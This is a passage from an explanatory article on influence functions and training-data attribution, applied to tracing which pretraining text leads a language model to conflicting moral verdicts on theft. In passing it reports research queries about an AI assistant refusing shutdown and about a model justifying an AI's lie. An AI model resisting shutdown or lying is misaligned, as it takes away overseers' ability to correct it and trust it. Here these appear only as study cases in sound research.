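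Finally, most of a corpus belongs to none of the four types. Even counting every web page about religion, crime and law, or literature, and every forum page on any subject, the four types make up at most 22% of the tokens in the sample of Wettig and colleagues. Personal blogs account for 22.9% and news articles for 9.0%, and both are full of moral judgments. Theology is too. Thomas Aquinas argues that a person in extreme need who takes another's property does not commit theft, and he does so in the *Summa Theologiae*, which is neither scripture nor modern academic philosophy. The researcher needs a fifth category for all such writing and has to compute its influence along with the rest. If she forced every document into one of the four types, she could mistake a verdict the model had learned from newspaper columns for one it had learned from law or advice forums.

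## How does an influence function connect a document to a verdict?

With a stable verdict pair and a labelled corpus, a researcher can use an influence function to estimate how each document affected each verdict. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it to deep learning, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

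### From extra weight to a changed answer

Let θ stand for the list of all the model's parameters and L(z, θ) for the loss on a document z. Training tries to minimise the average loss over all n documents:

J(θ) = [L(z₁, θ) + L(z₂, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)] / n

The parameters θ* minimize the average loss J. The gradient of J is zero at θ*, because no small change to any parameter would reduce the average. The gradients of individual documents' losses are generally not zero there. Slightly raising a given parameter would lower the loss on some documents and raise it on others, and at θ* these effects cancel.

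Suppose the researcher gives one document z, say a chapter of Exodus, a small extra weight ε. Training would then minimise J(θ) + ε L(z, θ). Setting ε to 1/n is equivalent to adding a second copy of the chapter, and setting it to −1/n is equivalent to deleting it. The documents' gradients no longer cancel at θ*, so the best parameters shift slightly.

How far the parameters shift depends on curvature, the rate at which the slope of the average loss changes as a parameter moves. If a parameter has a curvature of 2, moving it by 0.005 creates a slope of 0.01 that pulls it back. So if the extra weight on the chapter pulls with a strength of 0.01, the parameter settles 0.005 away from its old value. With a curvature of 1, it would settle 0.01 away. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the other training points.

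For many parameters, the curvature is a square table of numbers called the *Hessian*, H. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for parameter i changes as parameter j moves. If the parameters shift by a small amount Δ, the gradient of the average loss changes from zero to about HΔ. At the new optimum this has to cancel the gradient of the extra term:

HΔ + ε ∇L(z, θ*) ≈ 0

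Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss on the chapter. Solving for the shift gives

Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The shift in the parameters is the chapter's gradient multiplied by the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, which is the matrix equivalent of dividing by the curvature. The formula has a minus sign because training moves parameters against the gradient.

The last step is from the parameters to the answer. Let f(θ) be the *query*, the model output whose sources the researcher is looking for, expressed as a number. Its gradient ∇f gives the rate at which the query changes with each parameter. Multiplying each rate by the shift in that parameter and adding up the results gives the change in the query:

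change in f ≈ ε × I(z), where I(z) = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

I(z) is the *influence* of the document on the query. The raised T means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and the products are added up. A positive influence means that giving the document more weight would raise the query and removing the document would lower it.

Published scores don't all follow this sign convention. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score also marks an example whose removal should make the model less confident in its prediction. But in *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026), a positive score marks harmful text, meaning text whose removal lowers the loss. Anyone reusing published scores or code should check the sign first, because misreading it swaps the documents that support a verdict with those that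 oppose it.

### What the formula assumes

The derivation assumes that training reached a true minimum, that the loss curves upwards in every direction from there, and that the change in weight is small. The first two assumptions fail for large language models. Developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, partly to save money and partly to avoid fitting the training text too closely. Many parameter settings may also fit the text equally well, which makes the loss flat in some directions. A flat direction has zero curvature, so the formula would divide by zero. Where the curvature is negative, the formula would give a shift in the wrong direction.

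The usual repair is to replace H with an approximation that has no negative curvature, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, and to add a small constant called *damping* to the curvature in every direction. Grosse and colleagues use both. (Even the repaired table is far too large to compute exactly for a language model, so methods such as EK-FAC and TrackStar approximate it further.)

As Grosse and colleagues explain, the repaired formula also estimates how the finished model would change if someone trained it a little more on one document, with penalties for altering its predictions on the other training data and for moving far from its present parameters. This is slightly different from estimating how the model would have turned out if it had been trained without scripture. If the model formed a general concept of theft from scripture early in training, then built on that concept as it learned from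 later text, the formula could easily miss scripture's contribution. Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss large reorganisations of a model during training.

### Turning a verdict into a query

The formula requires a query with a gradient, so the verdict, which is a word, must be represented by a differentiable quantity. Grosse and colleagues used the log-probability of a whole answer given its prompt. In the medicine case, the answer to the plea might begin with two sentences of sympathy, recommend a charity that helps with medical bills, and then call the theft permissible. The log-probability of that answer is a sum over all its tokens, perhaps eighty of them. Only a few of those tokens express the verdict, so the influence scores would mostly reflect the rest of the answer.

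A *contrastive query* avoids most of this by comparing the two verdicts at a single point. The researcher ends both prompts with the same opening words, such as "In this case, the act is", and computes

f = log p("wrong" | prompt) − log p("permissible" | prompt)

The quantity f is the log-odds of "wrong" over "permissible". It is positive when "wrong" is more probable, negative when "permissible" is more probable, and zero when they are equally probable. If the model gives "wrong" a probability of 95% and "permissible" 5%, f is log 19, or about 2.9.

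A document that raises the probability of both verdicts by the same proportion does not change the log-odds. For example, a forum thread might teach the model to finish such a sentence with a blunt judgment, which would add 0.3 to the log-probability of each verdict word and leave the log-odds the same. Documents about medicine or distress also have no effect on the log-odds, unless they favour one verdict over the other.

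The influence on the log-odds equals the influence on "wrong" minus the influence on "permissible". *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) used a similar difference to trace grammar and facts in small language models. It compared sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and looked for training sentences with more influence on the correct version. For reflexive pronouns like "himself", and for words like "anymore" that normally need a negation, the contrast was essential for finding training sentences with the relevant construction. For two other grammatical patterns and for facts, ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone gave fairly similar results. The tests did not include moral verdicts, so how much the contrast would help there is unknown. It still seems worth using, because it takes almost no extra computation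 and whole answers to moral questions contain a lot of text besides the verdict.

The contrastive query can still pick up things other than moral judgment. "Wrong" also appears in "something went wrong", so a thread about a broken printer might make the word more probable. A shift from "wrong" to a synonym such as "immoral" would also lower f, even though the moral judgment is the same. To reduce these problems, the researcher can repeat the calculation with another pair of words, such as "unacceptable" and "acceptable", and trust only the documents that score highly both times. The researcher should also check that the verdict after the fixed opening words matches the one in the model's ordinary answers, since the opening words might change the verdict.

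### An example with two parameters

A two-parameter model with invented numbers shows how the scores behave. The model answers "wrong" to prompt A, the exam question, and "permissible" to prompt B, the plea. The curvature is 2 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, and moving one parameter does not change the slope for the other. The gradient of the log-odds is (4, 1) under prompt A and (2, 3) under prompt B.

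Each document has a *push*, the direction in which training on it moves the parameters (−∇L in the formula). To get an influence score, first divide the query gradient by the curvatures. This gives (4/2, 1/1) = (2, 1) for prompt A and (2/2, 3/1) = (1, 3) for prompt B. Then multiply by the document's push, entry by entry, and add. For the legal document, the influence on "wrong" is

prompt A: 2 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = 1.5
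prompt B: 1 × 1 + 3 × (−0.5) = −0.5

| Document | Push | Influence on "wrong", prompt A | Influence on "wrong", prompt B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripture | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Law | (1, −0.5) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Forum post | (0, −1) | −1 | −3 | 2 |
| Philosophy | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | −1 | 1.5 |

Dividing by the curvature can change the sign of a score, even in a model this small. Without the division, the legal document's score under prompt B would be 2 × 1 + 3 × (−0.5) = 0.5, and the document would seem to support "wrong" in the plea when it supports "permissible". Koh and Liang found a similar error with a model that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left out the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 seemed to help the model recognise a test image of a 7, although many of them made it harder.

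When each verdict is analyzed separately, scripture has the largest influence on "wrong" under prompt A, and the forum post most strongly supports "permissible" under prompt B. The researcher might then naturally report that the exam answer came from scripture and the answer to the plea came from forums.

The last column measures each document's influence on the gap between the two log-odds, which is the contradiction itself, and it gives a different ranking. Law and the forum post tie for first, and scripture is last. Scripture favours "wrong" under both prompts, so half of its effect on the exam answer cancels. The legal document favours "wrong" in the exam and "permissible" in the plea, so it supports both of the model's verdicts, as does the philosophy document. If real legal text behaved like this, the contradiction would come partly from within one source type, contrary to the hypothesis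 that each verdict has its own source type.

Both rankings are correct. Prompt A's column is relevant to why the model condemns the theft in an exam, and the last column to why its answer changes with the wording. Since the two can point to different source types, the researcher should choose the query before seeing any scores. The researcher should also choose the amount of damping beforehand, because it can change the ranking. For example, adding 1 to both curvatures would break the tie in the last column, with law at about 1.17 and the forum post at 1.

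A document can oppose a verdict that the model still gives. In the example, the forum post has an influence of −1 under prompt A, yet the model answers "wrong". Such opposition is unavoidable at a true minimum, because the pulls of all the documents cancel there and their influences on any query add up to zero. The influences of the four documents in the table add up to 3 under prompt A, so those of the rest of the corpus would have to add up to −3.

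Influence scores across the whole corpus add up to zero, so they can't be read as shares of the credit, such as 40% of a verdict coming from scripture. A score describes only which way and how far a verdict would move if a document had more weight. The direction may be surprising. In an image model that Koh and Liang studied, some of the training images that most helped it to recognise a fish were photographs of dogs. Similarly, a document that excuses one theft might strengthen the model's condemnation of another.

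### Sums and averages

To compare source types, the researcher has to combine the scores of many documents. Suppose the corpus contains 10 scripture documents and 1,000 forum posts, each with the scores in the table. Under prompt A, scripture has an average influence of 2 and a total of 20, while the forum posts have an average of −1 and a total of −1,000. The size of scripture's influence is therefore twice that of the forum posts by average, but one fiftieth by total.

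The average predicts how one more document of that type would change the verdict. The total predicts how the verdict would change if every document of that type had, say, 1% more weight. The claim that a model learned a verdict *mainly* from one type of text is closer to a claim about totals. But a type can have a large total just because it has many documents, so the averages are needed too.

A group's size does not always determine its total influence, however. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) studied a medical dataset in which automatic rules had labelled the examples. The rules that labelled more examples had more influence on the model's test performance, but the more accurate rules did not. In a second dataset, written by paid workers, the number of examples each worker wrote did not predict that worker's influence.

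An average per document also depends on how the corpus divides its text. One corpus might store Exodus as a single document and another as forty, one per chapter, which would change the average but not the amount of scripture. An average per token avoids this problem.

Opposing effects can cancel in an average as well as in a total. Lee and colleagues trained small models on a mixture of web text and arithmetic written in four formats, then scored blocks of text by their effect on new problems. Their method follows the actual training steps instead of using the curvature formula. Blocks of worked examples were more than twice as common among both the most helpful 5% and the most harmful 5% of blocks as in the whole corpus, and the mean score of the worked-example blocks was close to zero. Yet when the researchers deleted these blocks from a further stretch of training, the model solved none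 of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they deleted the same number of random blocks.

The worked examples had the same format as the test problems, so deleting them may have removed practice with the format as well as with arithmetic. Even so, the mean score did not show how much the model depended on them, so a researcher should also look at the strongest positive and negative scores.

### Removing a whole group

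Removing an entire source type, as Lee and colleagues did, may also have an effect that summed scores don't predict. In the formula, a group's influence is exactly the sum of its members' influences because the formula assumes a small change. When the change is large, the sum can be badly wrong.

One reason is that the removed documents themselves helped hold the parameters in place. Each forum post's score is calculated as if the other 999 posts were still in the training data. Removing all of them also removes the curvature they supplied, so the remaining documents can pull the parameters much further. Koh and colleagues point out that removing any one member of a cluster might hardly change a model, although removing the whole cluster would change it much more.

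The two-parameter model shows how large the error can be. Suppose the corpus has 4,000 documents, and the log-odds of "wrong" under prompt B is −3, which gives "wrong" a probability of about 5% if those are the only two answers. The 1,000 forum posts have a total influence of −3,000 under this prompt. Removing them should therefore raise the log-odds by 3,000/4,000 = 0.75, to −2.25, and the verdict would still be "permissible". But suppose the forum posts also supplied 0.8 of the second parameter's curvature of 1. Without them the curvature is 0.2, so the parameter moves five times as far:

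−3 + 5 × 0.75 = 0.75

The log-odds is now positive, so the verdict has flipped to "wrong". The correction, called a one-step Newton approximation, uses the curvature of the loss on the remaining documents. In most of Koh and colleagues' tests, it came very close to the result of retraining.

Those tests are also fairly encouraging about plain sums, at least for simple models. For each of five datasets, Koh and colleagues formed 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data, then retrained a logistic regression (a basic statistical classifier) without each group. Ranking the groups by predicted effect gave nearly the same order as ranking them by actual effect, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, where 1 means an identical order. The predictions usually underestimated the size of the effect. This agreement isn't guaranteed, and they also constructed artificial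 data in which the predicted effect had the opposite sign to the Newton approximation.

Summed influence scores did much worse in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026), which tested groups of similar examples and included small neural networks. Their rank correlation with the effect of retraining was strong in some settings and close to zero in others. Documents of one genre tend to be similar, and language models are neural networks, so these results are probably a better guide to how well sums work for source types than the logistic regression results.

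Heo and colleagues improve the estimate by allowing for curvature in the query as well as in the training loss. For two documents a and b, their estimate becomes

effect of removing both ≈ −[I(a) + I(b)]/n + [κ(a, a) + 2κ(a, b) + κ(b, b)]/(2n²)

The first part is the usual sum. The interaction term κ(a, b) depends on how similarly the two documents shift the model's parameters, measured by the shifts' effect on the query. Each interaction is tiny, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 in a group of 10 documents to 499,500 in a group of 1,000. Adding the interactions brought the estimates closer to the retraining results in all six of Heo and colleagues' settings, and raised the rank correlation by as much as 0.67.

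When the query is a loss, similar examples with the same label are redundant because the second adds less than the first. Similar examples with different labels are complementary because together they show the model where one category ends and the other begins. Moral text might work the same way. A law textbook that condemns a theft and a forum thread that forgives a nearly identical one could together teach the model a distinction that neither would teach alone, and dividing the credit between law and forums would miss this. But the log-odds of a verdict can curve in either direction, so a researcher would have to compute the interactions rather than assume that similar documents are redundant.

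The problem also appears in a model of more realistic size, Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Heo and colleagues used influence to choose about 5% of a pool of 270,000 instruction examples for training it. The model averaged 57.3 over seven tests when trained on the examples with the highest individual scores, compared with 63.0 for a random choice and 66.9 for a choice that allowed for interactions between examples. The examples with the highest scores tend to resemble one another, so a model gains little from training on all of them.

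By contrast, the scores could well understate the influence of scripture. Each of the many pages that quote "Thou shalt not steal" may have a score close to zero, yet the model might stop condemning the theft if it were trained without any of them.

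## Can influence be computed over a full pretraining corpus?

The number of entries in a model's curvature table is the square of its number of parameters, so a model with two parameters has a table with four entries. The smaller Olmo 3 model has 7 billion parameters, so its table would have 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries and, at two bytes each, would fill about 98 million terabytes. The influence formula also requires a gradient for every training document. Each gradient is a list of 7 billion numbers, or 14 gigabytes, and the corpus contains about 1.26 billion unique documents, so storing all the gradients would take nearly 18 million more terabytes.

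The full curvature matrix is too large to store or invert, so practical methods replace it with a simpler approximation. Most of them also compress the gradients or search only part of the corpus.

### Simplifying the curvature

Gradient similarity, the method that needs the least compute, leaves out the curvature and multiplies the query's gradient directly by the document's. It takes one forward and one backward pass per document, about as much compute as training on that document once. In the two-parameter example, leaving out the curvature reversed the sign of the legal document's score under the plea, and the same could happen in a real model.

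Long documents can also score highly whatever they are about, because a document's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found that raw products often ranked long, irrelevant passages at the top, and that dividing each gradient by its magnitude greatly improved the results. But the rescaled scores compare only the gradients' directions, so a long court opinion and a one-line comment count equally if their gradients point the same way. The sum of these scores therefore no longer estimates how far a whole source type moves the verdict. To estimate totals, a researcher can store each gradient's magnitude and multiply it back in.

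EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) simplifies the curvature by ignoring interactions between the network's layers. Within each layer, it approximates the full curvature table using two much smaller ones, which record how the layer's inputs vary together and how the gradients at its outputs vary together. It then corrects the curvature along each direction defined by the small tables. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full table would have about 280 trillion entries, while the two small ones have about 34 million in total.

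Before 2023, the largest model anyone had applied influence functions to was an image model with 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to reach 52 billion. Computing the curvature was then no longer the main obstacle, but they still needed a gradient for every document they searched. They reduced this computation by using each gradient for dozens of queries at once and, in some searches, by first filtering the documents by the words they shared with the query. Even so, they could search only a fraction of the pretraining corpus, and they expect they missed some sequences more influential than the ones they found. They also left out all parameters outside the multilayer perceptrons, the parts of the network that process each token separately.

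Filtering by shared words may discard more of the influential text in larger models. One of the queries was a dialogue in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, all twenty of the most influential sequences shared short strings of words with the dialogue, such as "continue existing", but were mostly unrelated in meaning. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequences shared few words with it. One was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay, and another described a man close to death in the desert. If the same is true of moral verdicts, such a filter could remove much of the text that taught a large model to be lenient towards the desperate parent.

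### TrackStar and the first search without a filter

Chang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of cleaned web pages with 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. They then scored every passage against 5,415 factual prompts, without filtering the passages first. Earlier studies of models with billions of parameters had used fewer than 100 queries and a small part of the corpus.

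Their method, TrackStar, replaces each gradient with a shorter list of numbers:

G(z) = R^(−1/2) P [∇L(z) / √V]

V contains the training program's existing estimate of the typical squared gradient for each parameter. Dividing by √V keeps a few parameters with very large gradients from dominating the score. P is a random projection that combines the gradient's billions of entries into 65,536 numbers while roughly preserving the angles between gradients. R is a small curvature matrix estimated from the projected gradients. TrackStar then divides the resulting vector by its magnitude and scores each passage by the dot product of its vector with the query's.

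At first, many of the high-scoring passages merely resembled the template of the factual prompts. Chang and colleagues therefore mixed gradients from the prompts into R, which weakens whatever the prompts have in common. In the medicine case, this could lower the scores of documents from which the model learned only how to answer an exam question. But if every prompt is also a question about whether an act is wrong, the same step could weaken the moral content that the researcher wants to trace. To avoid this, she would need to include exam questions on other subjects.

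A method that works on a small collection can also fail on a large one. TRAK, an earlier method based on projected gradients, did fairly well at picking out the sentence stating a fact from 300 alternatives. It scored 0.401 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means a correct sentence always ranks first. When Chang and colleagues ran it on 19.6 million sentences, the score fell to 0.001.

### Methods that avoid the curvature table

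EK-FAC's two-table approximation causes errors that more data cannot remove. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the table by studying many slightly different versions of the model. Starting from the trained parameters, they take small, noisy training steps while a penalty pulls the parameters back towards their starting values. At each of many stops, or draws, they record the loss on every document and the value of the query. The influence of a document is then

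I(z) = −Cov[L(z, θ), f(θ)]

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the two quantities tend to rise and fall together, and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. If the log-odds of "wrong" rise whenever the loss on a chapter of Exodus falls, the covariance is negative and the chapter supports "wrong".

Every draw requires a forward pass over all the documents. A forward pass takes about a third as much compute as a forward and backward pass together, so 300 draws take about as much as computing every document's gradient 100 times. Kreer and colleagues recommend EK-FAC for searching many documents and their own method for a few queries or for individual tokens. Their method might therefore suit a shortlist. In the forum reply about the stolen insulin, for instance, it could compare the influence of the quoted commandment with that of the surrounding advice. The method has errors of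 its own, because these nearby models are hard to sample accurately and nobody has a rigorous way to choose the strength of the pull.

In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) choose up to 1,000 overlapping subsets of the training data. For each subset, they learn a small adjustment to the model's internal activations that imitates further training on it. They apply every adjustment to a query, measure how the output shifts, and look for a small set of documents that could explain all the shifts. On models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, the method was over 12 times faster than the strongest competing methods. But it assumes that only a few documents matter for a given output, which poorly fits a verdict learned from thousands of repetitions of "Thou shalt not steal" that each have a weak influence.

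Dagli and colleagues also include a moral example. When prompted to justify an AI's lie, Qwen-2.5-32B generated a defense based on privacy, which the method traced to journalism about sentient AI and policy text on data rights. This fits the idea that models' moral arguments draw on different kinds of writing. But it is only one example, with no opposing verdict. Qwen's corpus is also private, so the search cannot have covered all of the model's training data.

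### Following the training path

All of these methods analyze the finished model. Path-following methods instead trace a document's effect through the training steps, so they do not require training to have reached a minimum of the loss.

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) calculate this effect exactly for small changes in a document's weight. They fix the order of the data and every random choice, so that the same weights always produce the same model. After training, their algorithm works backwards from the last step to the first. At each step, it reloads the model's state and the batch of documents, then computes how extra weight on each document at that step would have changed the model's result on the query. It also computes how sensitive that result is to the model's state one step earlier, which it uses for the next calculation. A document's influence is the sum of its contributions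 over all steps.

Ilyas and Engstrom estimate that each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. To check the scores, they removed random portions of the training data, retrained, and compared the predicted losses with the actual ones. When they removed 1% of the data, the rank correlation was 0.96 for a small image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller dataset). The correlation was lower when they removed more data.

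*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure, 0.98, with GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, whereas SOURCE, EK-FAC and TrackStar scored between 0.18 and 0.39. None of these tests covers language-model pretraining, and scripture is not a random 1% of a corpus.

MAGIC also requires smooth training, in which a small change to the data weights changes the influence scores only slightly. Many standard training procedures don't meet this condition. Ilyas and Engstrom often avoid this problem by treating the first few hundred steps as fixed, but then the scores don't account for the text from those steps.

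Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) show in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* that one backward calculation can handle any weighted sum of queries. The gap between the log-odds of "wrong" in the exam question and in the plea therefore takes one calculation instead of two, and the average gap over twenty paraphrases also takes only one. They also estimate separate scores for many queries using fewer calculations than queries. Their largest language model had 92 million parameters.

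SOURCE, described in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), is an approximation that takes less compute. It divides training into a few segments, treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each, and uses EK-FAC to estimate the curvature. It did especially well on models that had not converged or had gone through several stages of training. Olmo 3 is a good candidate because its developers trained it in stages and published intermediate checkpoints. For models such as Llama, whose developers released only the final parameters, outsiders can use path-following methods only on fine-tuning they do themselves.

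### The cost of several trillion tokens

TrackStar's published figures allow a rough estimate for a larger corpus. Chang and colleagues stored 65,536 numbers for each of 365 million passages. At four bytes per number, this comes to

365,000,000 × 65,536 × 4 ≈ 9.6 × 10¹³ bytes

which matches the 87 terabytes that they report, if a terabyte is 2⁴⁰ bytes. Uncompressed gradients would have taken up about 122,000 times as much space.

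Olmo 3's pretraining mix has 5.93 trillion tokens, 37 times as many as C4. If the researcher cut it into passages of the same average length (about 440 tokens), the index would take up 37 × 87 ≈ 3,200 terabytes. Copies of a document have the same gradient in the finished model, so she can compute it once and multiply the score by the number of copies. Storing one gradient for each of the 1.26 billion unique documents would reduce the index to about 300 terabytes.

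For computing time, a common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per parameter per token for a forward and backward pass:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (5.93 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.5 × 10²³ operations

A graphics processor (GPU) that sustained 400 trillion operations per second would need about 173,000 hours for this, roughly as long as it would need to pretrain the model. Computing gradients only for unique documents would cut the time to about 56,000 hours, if repeated documents are of average length. The table compares the methods on this basis, in multiples of one pretraining run. It leaves out the compute needed to fit the curvature and compress gradients, and the figures of 300 draws and six segments are illustrative.

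| Method | One query | Twenty separate queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity, EK-FAC or TrackStar | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| SOURCE with six segments | 2 | 2 |
| Bayesian influence with 300 draws | 33 | 33 |
| MAGIC | 3 to 5 | 60 to 100 |
| Retraining without each of the four source types | 4 | 4 |

MAGIC is much less attractive at this scale. With about as much compute as one MAGIC query takes, a developer could train four models, each without one source type, and ask them any number of questions. MAGIC would still give a score for every document, which retraining cannot do.

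Recent software reduces the storage problem more than the computing time. Bergson, an open-source library from the research group EleutherAI, can compute a document's gradient, score it against queries chosen in advance, and then discard it. For the whole Olmo 3 corpus, this would leave one number per document per query, about 5 gigabytes instead of 300 terabytes, and the gradients would not need compressing. But a new query requires another pass over the corpus, so the researcher must choose her prompts and verdict words first.

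*dattri-LLM*, by Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), speeds up the gradient calculations. A layer's gradient is the product of two smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. Using these tables directly can take less computation for a short document, while multiplying them out to get the full gradient may take less for a long one. The library estimates how much computation each method needs and picks the one that needs less for each layer and operation. It processed text on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library, and it handled models with up to 110 billion parameters on four GPUs. But each of those runs scored only 512 sequences of 512 tokens, about a 23-millionth of Olmo 3's pretraining mix. The library can therefore handle very large models, but searching a full corpus would still take a great deal of time.

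### What a sample saves and what it misses

A random sample of one document in a thousand would contain 1.26 million documents. Its index would take up 0.3 terabytes, and computing the gradients would take about 56 GPU-hours. The sample may be large enough for a common source type. If one document in a hundred were a legal text, the sample would contain about 12,600 of them, and their average influence would be a reasonable estimate of the average for all legal texts.

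The sample is less reliable for rare types of document. If one document in a million were a chapter from a translation of scripture, the whole corpus would have 1,260 such chapters. The sample would have one or two on average, with a 28% chance of having none. A researcher who found no influential scripture in this sample would have learned almost nothing about scripture's influence.

Even for a common source type, a random sample would miss most of the most influential documents. A sample of one in a thousand documents has only about a 10% chance of including any of the top hundred. The estimated average influence for a source type could therefore be badly off if much of its influence comes from a small fraction of its documents, as Anthropic's measurements suggest.

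It would be better to label the corpus first and then sample each type separately. Labeling a page with a small classifier takes far less compute than calculating a gradient from a 7-billion-parameter model. The researcher could score every scripture document and several hundred thousand from each of the other types, then estimate each type's total by multiplying its average score by its number of documents in the corpus. The text outside the four types needs the largest sample because it makes up most of the corpus. Classification errors would carry over into the totals.

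### Verbatim matches with OLMoTrace

Searching for matching text takes much less computation than computing influence. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that finds word-for-word matches between a model's output and trillions of training tokens. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there. Because the list is sorted, each comparison rules out half of the remaining entries, so a search through 5.93 trillion positions takes about 43 comparisons.

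*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how the tool works. For each word of the output, the tool finds the longest string that starts there and also occurs in the corpus. It adjusts the ends so that no string breaks off inside a word, and drops any string that lies within a longer match. In an answer about the singer Celine Dion, the matches included "Her career took off when she won the 1988". The tool then uses BM25, a standard formula that scores documents by the words they share with a text, to rank the documents that contain the matches.

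OLMoTrace does not use the model's parameters, so a match shows that the words were in the training data, but not that the model learned them there. Suppose the model tells the parent that "desperate times call for desperate measures". The tool might list thousands of pages containing the proverb, including gardening blogs, and removing any of them from the training data might leave the verdict unchanged. A long, unusual match is better evidence. If the answer repeated forty words of a forum reply, the model very probably learned them from a copy of that reply.

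Chang and colleagues compared BM25 and TrackStar on facts. They ranked the C4 passages with each method, then trained the model for a single step on one of the top passages at a time. BM25 was much better at finding passages that stated the fact, but its passages raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of only 0.83%, compared with 2.11% for TrackStar's.

Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke a long match into short pieces that occurred in many files, so the true source no longer ranked first. Replacing "pharmacist" with "chemist" in a moral argument would have the same effect. OLMoTrace is therefore useful for finding copied passages and quoted scripture, but a researcher cannot use its matches to decide which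 type of source the model learned its verdict from.

### What is feasible now

A university group could easily score a separate sample from each source type for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Under the assumptions above, five million documents of average length would take about 28 hours on a machine with eight GPUs, and probably a few days in practice. EK-FAC is also possible, since Quirke and colleagues ran it on a 14-billion-parameter model on one such machine. Scoring every unique document would occupy a thousand GPUs for two or three days, which is realistic only for a large laboratory or a well-funded project. MAGIC is practical for fine-tuning. Quirke and colleagues used it on a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained further on 130 million tokens, a tiny fraction of a pretraining corpus.

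The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model needs about 4.6 times as much computation per token, so the same sample would take five or six days. A TrackStar index would be no larger, because its size depends on the number of documents and the length of the compressed gradients. However, compressing a larger model's gradients to the same length may discard more information. Gradient similarity would fit on one machine, but EK-FAC would probably need several.

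The developer of a closed frontier model has the parameters, the corpus and usually the intermediate copies. If each document appeared once in training, scoring a thousandth of the corpus would take roughly a thousandth of the compute used for pretraining, whatever the model's size. Software may be a bigger obstacle than compute. Many recent large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. Bergson cannot yet compute gradients for those sub-networks in the most recent designs, so a developer would have to write that code itself.

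An outsider cannot use any of the gradient methods on a closed model. Her best option is probably to find an open model that gives the same pair of verdicts and trace them there. If Olmo 3 condemns the theft in the exam question and excuses it in the plea, its training data may suggest where a closed model learned to do so. But the two developers may have filtered the web differently, licensed different books and rewarded different answers, so the closed model could have learned the same contradiction from other text.

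## Do the documents with high influence scores cause the behaviour?

Suppose a researcher has scored a sample of Olmo 3's corpus and finds chapters of scripture near the top of the list for "wrong" in the exam question. She still doesn't know whether the model learned to condemn the theft from them, because the scores are estimates that use a simplified curvature and assume small changes. She can check directly with a *retraining test*, in which she trains a second model without the suspected text and sees whether the behaviour disappears.

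Researchers have used retraining to test influence scores in two ways. Some remove text they have good reason to think matters, confirm that the behaviour disappears, and then check whether that text had high influence scores. Others remove the highest-scoring text and measure what the model loses. The tests below cover grammar, facts and toxic language, where the right answer is easier to identify, and none concerns moral verdicts.

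### Finding text that is known to matter

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on pretraining data. They chose a property, such as the use of reflexive pronouns, and trained two models from the same initial parameters, one on the whole corpus and the other only on the sentences without the property. If the first model prefers "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself" and the second doesn't, the preference probably came from the removed sentences. The researchers then computed influence scores for the first model and counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the property.

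The models used the GPT-2 architecture and trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, at most about a thousandth of Olmo 3's pretraining mix. Most of the text came from Common Corpus. Because that sample contained few of the facts in the test, Sindlinger and colleagues trained another model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. For each test, they scored a sample of about 5 million sentences with gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without its final correction. The table shows results for the largest models, with the best influence method in each row.

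| What the model learned | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, text removed | Top ten with the property | Lexical search (BM25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars") | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% | Worse |
| Words that need a negation ("anymore") | 86.0% | 54.0% | Up to 51% | Worse |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | 58.7% | 44.5% | Up to 51% | About equal |
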